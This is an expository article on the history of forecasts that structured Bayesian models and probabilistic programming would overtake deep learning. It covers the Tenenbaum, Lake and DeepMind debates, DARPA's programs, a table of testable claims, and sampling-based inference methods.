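# How predictions that structured Bayesian models would overtake deep learning turned out

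## Bayesian models, probabilistic programs and neural networks around 2010

A structured Bayesian model specifies how data could have arisen, using a graph, a grammar, a set of logical rules or a computer program. It learns by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Between about 2010 and 2016, several cognitive scientists, a US defence research agency and a handful of start-ups argued that such models would soon change machine learning, and that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would fall short on its own. But deep learning became the leading approach, and parts of the Bayesian programme later returned in another form.

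### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule applies wherever several hypotheses might explain the same data. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h), its probability before anyone sees the data. The likelihood P(d|h) is the probability of the data d if h is true. The posterior probability P(h|d), which is what the learner should believe afterwards, is the product of the two, scaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one:

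P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) P(h′)

*How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) illustrates Bayes' rule with a man who coughs. He might have a cold, lung disease or heartburn. Colds and lung disease are both likely to cause coughing, but colds are more common. Heartburn is also common, but it is less likely to cause coughing. The cold therefore has the highest posterior probability.

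A number-guessing game shows how the rule applies to learning. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and guesses which others the program accepts. If the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly everyone thinks of powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online demonstration, works through the arithmetic. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100, so a random draw produces 16 with probability 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Each further draw multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so after four numbers it is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Someone who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as probable would still slightly favor it after seeing 16,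 but after all four numbers should think "powers of two" about 480 times as probable.

The likelihood alone can't explain how people generalize, though. The hypothesis "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has only four members, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", yet nobody thinks of it. Only the prior can rule it out. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the paper behind the demonstration, Tenenbaum gave the model a list of 5,083 hypotheses: every interval of consecutive numbers, plus familiar properties such as odd, square, prime or multiple of ten. Arbitrary sets like the one above are not on the list. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some generalizations to others that fit the same data. In a Bayesian model, most of that bias is in the prior, where anyone can read it and object to it.

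Tenenbaum compared the model with eight people, who rated the probability that various test numbers belonged to the concept. After seeing only 16, they gave hesitant, graded ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were close to either 0 or 1, and after 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell as the test numbers got further from the examples. The model reproduced all three patterns and accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. A version that ignored the size of the hypotheses accounted for 74%, and one that always took the smallest fitting hypothesis accounted for 47%. Eight people is a small sample and the model had two adjustable parameters, but it is impressive that one rule produces both the sharp and the graded patterns.

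### Programs that make random choices

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its outputs. A cut-down number game fits into three lines:

```
concept  = pick "powers of two" or "even numbers", with equal chances
examples = draw 4 numbers at random from concept
return examples
```

Running the program means making the choices in order. One run might pick "even numbers" and return 38, 4, 92 and 60. Conditioning the program means fixing something about the run, here that the output was 16, 8, 2 and 64, and asking what the earlier choices probably were. The chapter *Conditioning* in the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* describes this as reasoning backward from outcomes to initial conditions. Computing the answer is called inference.

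The crudest method of inference is to run the program many times, discard every run whose output doesn't match the data, and count how often each concept appears in the rest. "Powers of two" would outnumber "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. But only about one run in 2,600 produces exactly those four numbers in that order. With eight numbers to match, all powers of two, it would be one run in 3.4 million. Better methods exist, but the example illustrates why the computation required for inference matters so much for this approach.

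Probabilistic programs can express things that simpler models can't. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum gave a deliberately naive model of eye colour. A person's eye colour is random one time in ten, and otherwise it is the colour of the mother or the father, whose colour comes from the same rule. Because the function calls itself, a few lines cover a family tree of any depth, whereas a graph would need a node for every ancestor. They wrote the example in Church, a probabilistic programming language that can represent any distribution a computer can compute, but conceded that Church's fully general inference procedure is not usually practical.

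All of these programs are generative models, which describe how the data come about and so can produce new examples as well as classify existing ones. A discriminative model predicts the label directly from the data. It might give the probability that a photograph shows a horse, but it cannot produce a picture of one.

In the three-line program, a person wrote down both concepts in advance. In program induction, the learner also has to find the program, by searching for one that explains the examples. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) define the probabilistic version as a search, within some description language, for programs likely to have generated the data. The approach is appealing because a short program can capture a whole rule, but the number of programs to search through is enormous.

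### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes a signal on. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the outputs are useless. During training, the network receives an input, and a measure of error compares its output with the correct one. Starting at the output and working back through the layers, an algorithm called backpropagation uses calculus to efficiently find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. Each weight then moves a small step in that direction, and the cycle repeats with more examples, often a great many times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

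*Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) describes a small network that learned facts about living things by adjusting its weights. Given "canary" and "can", it had to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The network had no built-in division between plants and animals, but as it learned, its internal patterns of activity separated plants from animals first, and the different kinds of animals later. For a while it output "dog" for a goat, because dogs were more common in its training data.

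Training a neural network can also be described in terms of Bayes' rule. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, point out that each possible setting of the weights can count as a hypothesis, with the error as the negative logarithm of its likelihood. Gradient descent then moves towards a peak of the posterior, under a prior that treats all weights alike or favours small ones. Both camps could therefore accept the probability theory. They disagreed about whether the hypotheses should be concepts that a person can read, as in structured Bayesian models, or the long lists of numbers used in neural networks.

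### The case for structure

Around 2010 there were good reasons to bet on models with explicit structure. According to Griffiths and colleagues, structured statistical models had come to dominate the engineering of language processing. Lake and colleagues recount that the leading method in speech recognition since the late 1980s had been the hidden Markov model, a generative model in which a sequence of unseen states produces the sounds. Neural networks had been a leading approach in the late 1980s and early 1990s but had since lost that position. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes their results as modest for much of their history, although from the mid-2000s researchers were learning to train much larger networks.

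*How to Grow a Mind*, published in *Science* in March 2011, is probably the best short statement of the Bayesian side. It starts with the fact that a two-year-old can learn to use "horse" or "hairbrush" after seeing just a few examples. The extreme case, learning from a single example, is called one-shot learning. The examples alone don't determine the meaning, since three horses are equally good instances of "horse", "animal" and "horse other than a Clydesdale". Tenenbaum and colleagues argue that children must also draw on abstract knowledge with a definite structure.

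Structural assumptions can greatly reduce the number of hypotheses a learner has to consider. Twenty objects can form over a million different groups, but if the learner assumes that the objects belong on a branching tree and that words name branches, only 19 candidates are left. Assumptions about causes have a similar effect. Sixteen medical conditions allow roughly 10⁴⁶ networks of cause and effect. Assuming that some conditions are diseases and the rest symptoms, and that causes run only from diseases to symptoms, cuts this to about 10²³. Knowing which conditions are diseases cuts it to about 10¹⁸. With fewer hypotheses, the learner needs less data, provided that the truth is still among them or close by. This condition is important because a learner that assumes the wrong tree is worse off than one that assumes no tree.

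"How to Grow a Mind" uses hierarchical Bayesian models to explain how structure could be learned rather than innate. These models learn specific hypotheses and more general hypotheses about them at the same time. Kemp and Tenenbaum had built one that chose between forms of structure. It found a tree for animals, a left-to-right line for the votes of US Supreme Court judges and a ring for colours. In the paper's medical example, a model without the upper level still inferred false links between conditions after 80 patients and needed about 1,000 to recover the network perfectly. With the upper level, 20 patients were enough to learn that one class of conditions causes the other, and 80 gave nearly the whole network. Tenenbaum and colleagues use the term "the blessing of abstraction" for this ability to learn the general pattern before the details, which is possible because every patient and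 every link provides evidence about the pattern.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means learning from earlier tasks how to learn later ones faster. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by carrying over what it has inferred at its upper levels to new tasks. Another approach, which turned out to be very important, is to train a neural network on many small learning tasks.

The paper acknowledges that its successes came in small domains, with families of structures that the researchers had chosen. Everyday physics and psychology seemed to need the full power of probabilistic programs, but it was "not at all clear" how to constrain learning in anything so flexible. Inference by random sampling worked in rich models but was "very slow". Lake and colleagues discuss one remedy, amortized inference, which trains a neural network on many inference problems so that it can answer a new one quickly.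 The paper expresses the hope that the work will help build "more humanlike" AI systems, but gives no date.

Both psychologists and machine-learning researchers heard the argument. Tenenbaum gave a talk at the 2010 NIPS conference, which VideoLectures published as *How to Grow a Mind* (2011). According to the recording's summary, children learn far better than "conventional learning machines".

### Does structure have to come first?

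Psychologists had already debated the merits of structured Bayesian models and neural networks in 2010, when Griffiths and colleagues and McClelland and colleagues published opposing articles in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to start from the problem that a mind has to solve, work out the ideal solution, and only then ask how a brain approximates it. They saw the freedom to try different structures as the main advantage of this approach. In one experiment, people learned that a few animals shared some property and judged whether all mammals had it. A model with a tree structure matched their answers better than one with a two-dimensional map, but the map did better when the questions were about US cities. Griffiths and colleagues argued that a conventional neural network commits the modeller in advance to one kind of representation and to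 slow learning from errors.

McClelland and colleagues replied that trees and grammars might be rough descriptions of something that simpler processes produce. They compared this to an anthill, which has an elaborate architecture even though no ant has a plan of it. Ants move grains of dirt when certain gases build up, and the passages are a by-product. Trees also fit the world badly in places. Predatory birds, fish and mammals, for example, share traits that cut across the branches. A network can learn such partial regularities because it isn't limited to a single structure.

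Both sides used the example of a child who hears that dolphins are mammals. Griffiths and colleagues argued that the child can move dolphins to another branch of the taxonomy and at once change a whole set of inferences, which a neural network can't easily do. McClelland and colleagues doubted that children can either. They wrote that people can memorize the sentence, but deep reorganization takes years. Their case was weaker on the speed of learning. They noted in their own article that networks of this type suffer "catastrophic interference", in which rapid training on new, inconsistent facts wipes out old ones. Learning quickly from a few examples was therefore a real weakness of neural networks in 2010, and the Bayesians were right to criticize it.

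Both sides accepted that every learner has biases. Griffiths and colleagues said that every model builds in a space of hypotheses and that theirs made it explicit. In *Probabilistic Programming Versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, a later commentary co-written by Tenenbaum and Goodman, Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the explicit assumptions of probabilistic programs and the implicit ones of meta-learning. McClelland and colleagues held that general biases from the architecture and the learning procedure might be enough, and they listed how far such biases could go as an open question. The disagreement depended on that question, and small networks trained on a few dozen facts could not settle it.

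Griffiths and colleagues made one claim about engineering, which was that structured statistical models came closest, of the approaches psychologists had considered, to human-level performance in language, vision and reasoning. This was a fair assessment in 2010, but for vision it stopped being true about two years later.

### ImageNet, 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a benchmark for object recognition. Lake and colleagues report that it nearly halved the error rate of the best previous system. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. This design also builds in an assumption, that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another, but the assumption is very general and includes nothing about particular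 kinds of object. The network learned the rest by gradient descent. Millière attributes the broader rise of deep learning to better training techniques, much larger datasets and far more computing power.

Networks of this type came to dominate object recognition. In speech recognition, neural components gradually replaced hidden Markov models until the leading systems were entirely neural. In 2016 Lake and colleagues, who were critics of neural networks, wrote that these networks were once again a leading approach in machine learning. But the ImageNet network had needed a massive set of labelled photographs, while a child can learn to recognise horses from a few examples.

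## What was predicted between 2010 and 2017, and how firmly

Between 2010 and 2017, supporters of structured Bayesian models made four kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. The boldest was that the approach would displace deep learning. A more cautious claim was that deep learning would stall unless it got more built-in structure. The third was that probabilistic programming languages would make machine learning cheap and easy. The fourth was that human minds work like structured Bayesian models, which could be true even if no engineer ever wrote a probabilistic program.

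Hardly anyone predicted outright that structured Bayesian models would overtake deep learning. Most predictions were about tools or minds, and the warnings about deep learning usually came with qualifications.

### Church, 2010 and 2011

The grandest wording was in the headline of a 2010 MIT News article, *A grand unified theory of AI*. The article presented the programming language Church as a way to unite the rule-based AI of the 1950s and 60s with the statistical methods that had replaced it. Noah Goodman, then a research scientist at MIT, thought the field had lost too much by abandoning rules. Given that a cassowary is a bird, a Church program might calculate a high probability that cassowaries can fly, then lower that estimate when given the fact that they can weigh almost 200 pounds. Goodman said that with probabilistic reasoning "you get all that structure for free", whereas early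 AI researchers had to write down every such exception by hand.

The evidence was psychological. In one experiment, Goodman and Charles Kemp showed participants the pattern of emails among seven or eight employees of a made-up company, then asked them to guess the pattern at a second company. Participants who had seen a chain, in which Alice wrote to Bob and Bob to Carol, predicted another chain, and those who had seen a loop predicted a loop. A probabilistic program made almost exactly the same predictions, while conventional cognitive models predicted random patterns.

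Nick Chater of University College London, who co-wrote the 2010 article by Griffiths and colleagues, told MIT News that it was a "miracle" that Church ran at all. But he warned that it needed too much computation to serve as a general-purpose model of the mind, which was "a serious issue" for anyone hoping to use it on every problem. He attributed some of that computation to Church being new and poorly optimized. The MIT News article, which had the boldest headline, therefore already included the main obstacle. Neither Goodman nor Chater compared Church with neural networks, which weren't yet the leading approach.

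Goodman's own talks were mostly about minds. In *Reverse engineering intelligence*, a talk at a conference on human enhancement, Goodman (2010) proposed that thoughts are functions in a probabilistic language, which people combine into larger functions and use to reason under uncertainty. In one of his examples, a man, Bob, presses two buttons on a box and a light comes on. Nobody can tell from this whether one button would have been enough, yet people were confident that the box needs both. Goodman could reproduce their answer by combining a model of the box with a model of Bob, who probably wouldn't have pressed the second button without a reason. He brought up better machines at the very end, as something to build "once we master how human thinking works".

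A year later, Goodman (2011) was firmer. In *Probabilistic Programs*, the abstract of a talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence, he called probabilistic programming "the best way to merge logic and probability". But he was comparing it only with other ways to merge the two, so someone who doubted that machines needed explicit logic at all could have agreed with him.

### Promises of easier tools, 2013 to 2015

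DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the most practical promise, and the only one with a fixed schedule. In March 2013 it launched Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), a 46-month program due to end in 2017 (DARPA, 2013). The agency complained that every new application of machine learning took "a Herculean effort", even from a team of experts. Kathleen Fisher, the program manager, wanted to do for machine learning what high-level programming languages had done for software fifty years earlier. Programmers using those languages could leave the machine-specific instructions to a compiler. Similarly, users of a probabilistic language would describe the problem and leave the inference to the system.

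Most of the wording expressed goals and hopes. But DARPA also wanted applications that would need less data and give more accurate results, and it described these features as "inconceivable with today's technology". That was a strong claim about the alternatives, made only months after the ImageNet result of 2012. The promise also had several parts, and some could be fulfilled without the others. For instance, experts might become much more productive without any growth in the number of non-experts who build things.

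Picture, a probabilistic programming language for computer vision, raised similar hopes. It recovers three-dimensional shapes from flat images. MIT News' *Graphics in reverse* (2015) reported that programs of under 50 lines could compete with conventional systems of thousands of lines on some standard tasks. Tejas Kulkarni, an MIT graduate student and the work's first author, said "the whole hope" was to write short, flexible models "and then not do anything else", because general-purpose inference would solve the problem.

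Jianxiong Xiao, a Princeton computer scientist who had no part in the project, said that Picture "aims to solve nearly all tasks in computer vision". This is probably the closest anyone came to predicting that structured models would displace deep learning, since convolutional networks already dominated object recognition. Still, Xiao was describing an aim, and the group had tested Picture on only four problems. Kulkarni also saw a role for learning inside Picture, whose inference algorithms could adjust themselves to favour strategies that had worked well.

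### Two reviews in the same issue of *Nature*

In May 2015 *Nature* published reviews of probabilistic machine learning and deep learning a few pages apart. In the first, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, Ghahramani (2015) wrote that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence and scientific modelling". Researchers often spent months working out an inference method for a new model, and they made more mistakes at this step than at almost any other. A general-purpose inference engine would do it in minutes or seconds, which "will massively accelerate the deployment of machine learning systems". Ghahramani hedged his prediction of a revolution but not his prediction of faster deployment. He also wrote that "the coming decade promises substantial advances" based on the probabilistic framework.

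Ghahramani did not say that any of this would displace deep learning. He set aside data-rich problems such as speech recognition and image classification, and concentrated on problems where uncertainty matters, such as decisions that depend on how sure one is. He asked whether large datasets would make Bayesian methods unnecessary, because in many standard models the posterior shrinks to a single point as the data grow, leaving little uncertainty to represent. One of his answers was that a large dataset is often a collection of small ones. In personalised medicine, for example, there may be a lot of data overall but little about each patient. Like Chater, he thought the central challenge was to make the computation efficient.

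Almost any later success of deep learning would fulfil Ghahramani's ten-year forecast, because he counted a 384-million-parameter neural network for translating between English and French as a probabilistic model. A fairer test is whether the advances came from models that represent uncertainty about their own structure or parameters. He noted that the leading pattern-recognition networks did not overtly do this. His views were well within the mainstream of the field, and later that year he covered much of the same ground in an invited NIPS lecture, *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2015).

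In the other review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) expected deep learning to have "many more successes in the near future" because it needs very little engineering by hand and so can easily take advantage of more computation and data. This one-sentence argument implies that progress should continue for as long as computers and datasets keep growing.

LeCun and colleagues also described an earlier forecast that had gone wrong. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, and many believed that gradient descent would get stuck at poor settings of the weights, where no small change reduces the error even though much better settings exist. LeCun and colleagues reported that this is rarely a problem with large networks.

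Andrew Ng, another prominent advocate of deep learning, made a forecast with a clearer limit. He thought AI could probably do any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second, either already or in the near future. The forecast did not cover tasks that take people longer. Gary Marcus, a critic of the field, quotes it in *Deep learning a critical appraisal*.

### One character and one video game

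Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), published in *Science* in December 2015, represents handwritten characters as small programs and can learn a new character from a single example. In *5 Q's for Brenden Lake*, an interview for the Center for Data Innovation, the interviewer, New, told Lake that much of the press coverage implied that computers could now have the same capacity to learn as humans. Lake replied that he and his co-authors had made "some interesting progress" but that the algorithm "only works for handwritten characters". He thought its principles would carry over easily to speech and gestures, and less easily to vehicles, tools and furniture, and that other kinds of machine learning could adopt them too. His firmest claim was that more human-like algorithms would need the right form of representation, "not just learning from bigger data sets".

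The following year, Lake and colleagues developed this into the fullest version of the case. They distinguished learning as finding patterns that predict a label or a reward from learning as building a model of how the world works, which the learner can then use to explain, imagine and plan. They thought human learning was mainly model-building and the deep learning of the time was mainly pattern recognition.

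"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" proposed two challenges to measure the difference between how people and neural networks learn. The Characters Challenge is to learn a new handwritten character from one example well enough to recognise it, draw new versions of it, break it into parts and invent similar characters. The Frostbite Challenge is to learn an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's neural network DQN had learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, and had reached human level or better on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10% as well as a professional gamer, after about 924 hours of play against the gamer's two. A later version was close to random play after two hours, reached 46% of the professional's score after 231 hours and eventually reached 83%. Two of the paper's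 authors matched the professional's score after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practising for at most 20 minutes.

That last experiment was informal, and its two players knew what they were trying to show, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment, whereas DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues criticized AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on similar grounds. It had learned from 100 million games or more by the time it played the champion Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000, and it would have needed reprogramming to play many simple variants of Go.

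Their explanation was that people never start from scratch. Infants already expect solid objects to persist and other people to have goals, knowledge that Lake and colleagues called "start-up software". People then add to it by building new concepts out of familiar parts, working out causes, and using earlier learning to speed up later learning. One reviewer objected that the comparison with DQN was unfair because the human players, unlike the network, came to the game with years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this difference was their point.

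The paper was "agnostic" about where a machine should get its prior knowledge. It predicted that future neural networks would "look very different" from those of 2016. Researchers might build more structure into the networks, or the structure might be "learned from previous experience with related tasks". This qualification matters for judging the paper, because a network that picked up intuitive physics from its training would support the paper's list of ingredients.

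Lake and colleagues were more doubtful that scale alone would be enough. Some researchers hoped that large enough datasets, rich enough tasks and enough computing power would give networks everything people get from evolution and experience. Lake and colleagues thought the hope was worth exploring but were "not sure it is a realistic one". They argued that the brain's structure evolved through many alternatives over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights inside a structure that a researcher has already chosen. Building the ingredients from scratch in a fixed network therefore "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

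This is the paper's clearest prediction that deep learning could stall. Even with the "may", it would be wrong if a single fixed architecture, trained by gradient descent on a huge amount of data, came to learn new tasks as quickly and flexibly as people do.

Lake and colleagues made a few other claims without hedging. They wrote that a model "must include explicit representations of objects, identity, and relations" to capture the full compositionality of the mind, and that robots and personal assistants "cannot be pre-trained on all possible concepts they may encounter". But they exempted all AI that doesn't try to imitate human cognition, which they considered a perfectly reasonable way to work. They hoped for a combination in which neural networks would speed up inference in structured models, and did not predict that structured models would displace deep learning.

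### DeepMind's reply

Botvinick, Barrett and 17 colleagues at DeepMind (2017) answered them in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They accepted nearly the whole list of ingredients, including rich internal models, prior knowledge, compositionality and causality. But they argued that a system should learn its own models with as little hand design as possible, and that this approach had "the greatest chance of success as we scale toward real-world complexity".

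Botvinick and colleagues' main argument was about which subjects people can model by hand. Physics and psychology are unusually easy to model because people can draw on mature sciences. Lake had also built a good model of pen strokes. But Botvinick and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a comparably detailed model of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Dialogue is the best of these examples because later systems could settle the dispute about it.

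Botvinick and colleagues also disputed Lake and colleagues' objection that a neural model for generating characters needed extensive pretraining on other characters. They pointed out that BPL's designer had drawn on a lifetime of experience, so BPL depended on the designer's own "pretraining". This is a good point, but a difference remains. The designer could compress that experience into a few pages of assumptions, and the network in 2016 had no comparable shortcut.

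Botvinick and colleagues also rejected blank slates and were happy to build in general assumptions, as convolutional networks do. They cited a network that assumed only that a scene contains objects and relations. It learned how physical systems move and could handle numbers of objects that weren't in its training data. Other networks had learned how to learn, which they said offered "a novel route to install prior knowledge through learning rather than by hand". But they conceded that learning more from limited data was still a key challenge, and suggested that the two groups "may thus be following slowly converging paths".

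Some people in deep learning also expected a merger. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, predicted in his Keras Blog post *The future of deep learning* that networks would be combined with "formal algorithmic modules" for reasoning and abstraction. He wrote that this "will" happen, but was less firm about the benefits, saying that some of the resulting programs "could" generalize better.

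### The third wave

DARPA's leaders were blunter about the limits of deep learning. John Launchbury, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, divided AI into three waves in a talk that Technica Curiosa published as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts wrote down rules, as they do for tax software. In the second, engineers trained statistical models on large datasets. He put neural networks in this wave and called them "spreadsheets on steroids". In the third, systems would build models that explain what they perceive, and would use those models to reason and adapt.

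He gave examples of the second wave's flaws. An engineer could add a carefully designed distortion to a photograph of a panda, too slight for a person to notice, and a network would then classify it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. He called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". He also said that rules and statistical learning "by themselves are not going to be sufficient", without the "may" he had used earlier.

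Launchbury's example of the third wave closely resembled BPL. He said that a conventional system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to recognise handwriting well, but that one with a model of how the hand moves could learn from one or two. He added that there was "a whole lot of work to be done" and gave no date.

Prabhakar used the same three waves in *Powerful But Limited*, an undated set of slides from her time as DARPA's director. She called the second "amazingly effective" but saw "fundamental limitations" in it, among them "minimal reasoning ability". Her examples of third-wave technology included explainable AI, continuous learning and automatic causal models. Neither she nor Launchbury required the third wave to be Bayesian. A neural network that explained its decisions and coped with new situations might qualify, so it was rather safe to predict that a third wave would arrive, and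 riskier to claim that statistical learning alone would not produce it.

In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. The sum covered existing programs as well as new ones, and possible projects ranged from faster vetting for security clearances to protecting machine learning against attack, so it was not all for probabilistic programs. Steven Walker, by then DARPA's director, made the firmest claim about the limits of current systems. He said their training had to "cover every eventuality", which was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

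### Tests for each claim

Few of these forecasters said what would prove them wrong. PPAML had an end date, and Lake and colleagues offered their two challenges. For the other claims, the table uses tests that follow from their wording. Engineering results alone can't settle the claims about minds, which also need evidence from psychology.

| Kind | Claim | Author and date | Deadline | Would count for it | Would count against it |
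|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Structured Bayesian models will replace deep learning | Nobody outright; Xiao came closest, in MIT News, 2015 | None | The leading vision, speech or language systems are structured Bayesian models | The leading systems are still neural networks |
| Displacement, weaker form | The probabilistic framework will bring substantial advances | Ghahramani, 2015 | About 2025 | Major advances come from models that represent their own uncertainty | Major advances come almost entirely from models that don't |
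| Stall | Fixed networks may never learn the ingredients of human-like learning, however much data they get | Lake and colleagues, 2016 | None | Networks with far more training still need many examples of each new character or many hours with each new game | A network with a fixed, general design learns them about as fast and as flexibly as people |
| Stall | Rules and statistical learning will not be sufficient by themselves | Launchbury, in Technica Curiosa, 2017; similar limits in Prabhakar, undated | None | Systems stay unreliable and reason poorly until engineers add explicit explanatory models | Trained networks reason and adapt reliably without them |
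| Stall | Training cannot cover every eventuality | Walker, for DARPA, 2018 | None | Trained systems keep failing in unfamiliar situations | They cope with unfamiliar situations without retraining |
| Tools | Probabilistic languages will let non-experts build better applications with less data | DARPA, 2013 | 2017 | Many non-experts build accurate applications in these languages | Users still need to be experts in inference, or choose other tools |
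| Tools | Short models and general-purpose inference will solve vision problems | Kulkarni, in MIT News, 2015 | None | One inference system handles new vision tasks with no extra work | Each task needs its own inference method, or networks do it better |
| Tools | Automatic inference will massively speed up deployment | Ghahramani, 2015 | None | Inference on new models takes minutes and many more systems reach users | Inference stays slow or needs tuning by hand |
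| Minds | Thoughts are functions in a probabilistic language | Goodman, 2010 | None | Such models predict people's judgements in new experiments better than rivals do | Models without explicit programs predict them as well or better |
| Minds and machines | Probabilistic programming is the best way to merge logic and probability | Goodman, 2011 | None | Systems that reason well under uncertainty rely on probabilistic programs | Other systems reason as well without them |
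| Minds | People learn fast because they build causal models out of reusable parts | Lake and colleagues, 2016 | None | People's errors and generalizations match those of such models | Learners without such models show the same errors and generalizations |
| Contrary | Deep learning will have many more successes because it needs little hand engineering | LeCun and colleagues, 2015 | "Near future" | Results keep improving with more computation and data | Progress stops, or depends on hand-built knowledge |
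| Contrary | AI can probably automate tasks that take people under a second | Ng, quoted in *Deep learning a critical appraisal*, 2016 | "Near future" | Networks handle most quick mental tasks | Many ordinary quick tasks stay out of reach |
| Contrary | Systems that learn their own models will cope best with real-world complexity | Botvinick and colleagues, 2017 | None | Learned systems master dialogue and other subjects with no ready-made theory | Hand-designed models master them first |
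| Merger | Networks will combine with program-like modules | Chollet, on the Keras Blog, 2017 | None | Leading systems use both networks and explicit programs | Networks alone do as well |

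## Probabilistic programming languages and the cost of inference

The main attraction of probabilistic programming languages was that users could leave inference to the system. Avi Pfeffer told an engineering conference that "all you have to do is represent the model in code" (*Probabilistic Programming*, 2019). He had worked on such languages since 1997, most recently at the research contractor Charles River Analytics.

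No known system can perform inference quickly for every model. For example, a program can flip a coin to set each unknown in a logic puzzle, then check whether the results satisfy all the rules. Conditioning on the rules being satisfied amounts to solving the puzzle, and no known algorithm solves every such puzzle quickly. A language that accepts any program therefore accepts some that its inference engine can't handle. Inference also ran into problems on ordinary models, and these problems depended on the inference method.

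### Drawing samples

Pfeffer explained inference with a corner kick in football. In his program, the centre forward is tall with probability 0.3, the cross is accurate with probability 0.5, and the goalkeeper is good with probability 0.6. A good header has probability 0.8 if the centre forward is tall and the cross is accurate, and 0.1 otherwise. A goal has probability 0.7 if there is a good header and the goalkeeper is poor, and 0.3 otherwise. The inference problem is to calculate the probability that the cross was accurate, given that the team didn't score.

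Rejection sampling, the crude method from the number game, throws away every run with a goal and calculates the share of the rest that had an accurate cross. Pfeffer showed four runs. Three had no goal, and two of those had an accurate cross, which gives an estimate of about 67%. The exact answer is about 49%, so three runs are far too few. A few thousand would usually get within a percentage point or two, and would take very little computing time because two runs in three end without a goal and are kept.

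More detailed observations require far more runs. Suppose the program flips a fair coin 20 times, and the user wants runs that match one particular sequence of heads and tails. Each flip halves the chance of a match, so only one run in 2²⁰, or about a million, is accepted. At a million runs per second, the program yields about one accepted sample per second. With 40 flips it yields one every 13 days, and with 60 flips one every 36,000 years.

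Faster hardware hardly helps. Stanford University's *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), the final report of a DARPA project under Noah Goodman, describes simple models that ran on a graphics processor at about a billion samples per second. That is a thousand times faster than in the coin example, but it allows only ten more flips in the same time.

A user who knows some statistics can do much better by using only the number of heads, which contains all the information relevant to whether the coin is fair. A fair coin gives exactly ten heads in about one run in six. But the system was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

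Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids starting from scratch each time. It begins with one complete set of random choices, x, that could have produced the data d. It then proposes a change, usually a small one, to get x′, and decides whether to keep it. The standard rule, Metropolis–Hastings, accepts the change with probability

α = min(1, [P(x′, d) q(x | x′)] / [P(x, d) q(x′ | x)])

P(x, d) is the probability that the program makes the choices x and outputs d, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the q terms cancel. The chain then always accepts a change that makes the run more probable, and if a change halves the run's probability, the chain accepts it half the time. Because the rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, it doesn't require computing the sum over all hypotheses in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

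In the number game with 16, 8, 2 and 64, a chain at "even numbers" always accepts a move to "powers of two" but accepts the move back only about once in 4,800 tries. In the long run it therefore spends about 4,800 times as long at "powers of two", which matches the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities under Bayes' rule.

Convergence can take a very long time, though. Successive samples are nearly identical, so thousands of steps may provide only as much information as a few independent samples. The chain can also get stuck if two good explanations of a photograph differ in many choices at once and every explanation in between is bad. It may then stay near the first one it finds for impractically long, and nothing in a single chain's samples would show that it had missed the other.

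Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes longer steps by using gradients, the same slope information used to train neural networks. Goodman's group used it to design stable stacks of blocks, a problem that was intractable for ordinary MCMC. But HMC needs quantities that vary smoothly, such as the position of a block, so it can't use gradients to move between discrete hypotheses like "even numbers" and "powers of two".

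Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) starts many runs side by side and pauses them at each observation. It weights each run by how well it fits that observation, then copies runs with high weights and drops runs with low ones. In the coin example, about 500 of 1,000 runs match the first flip. SMC copies these to get back to 1,000 and moves on to the second flip. After 20 flips, it has 1,000 runs that match the whole sequence. Rejection sampling would need about a billion runs to produce that many matches.

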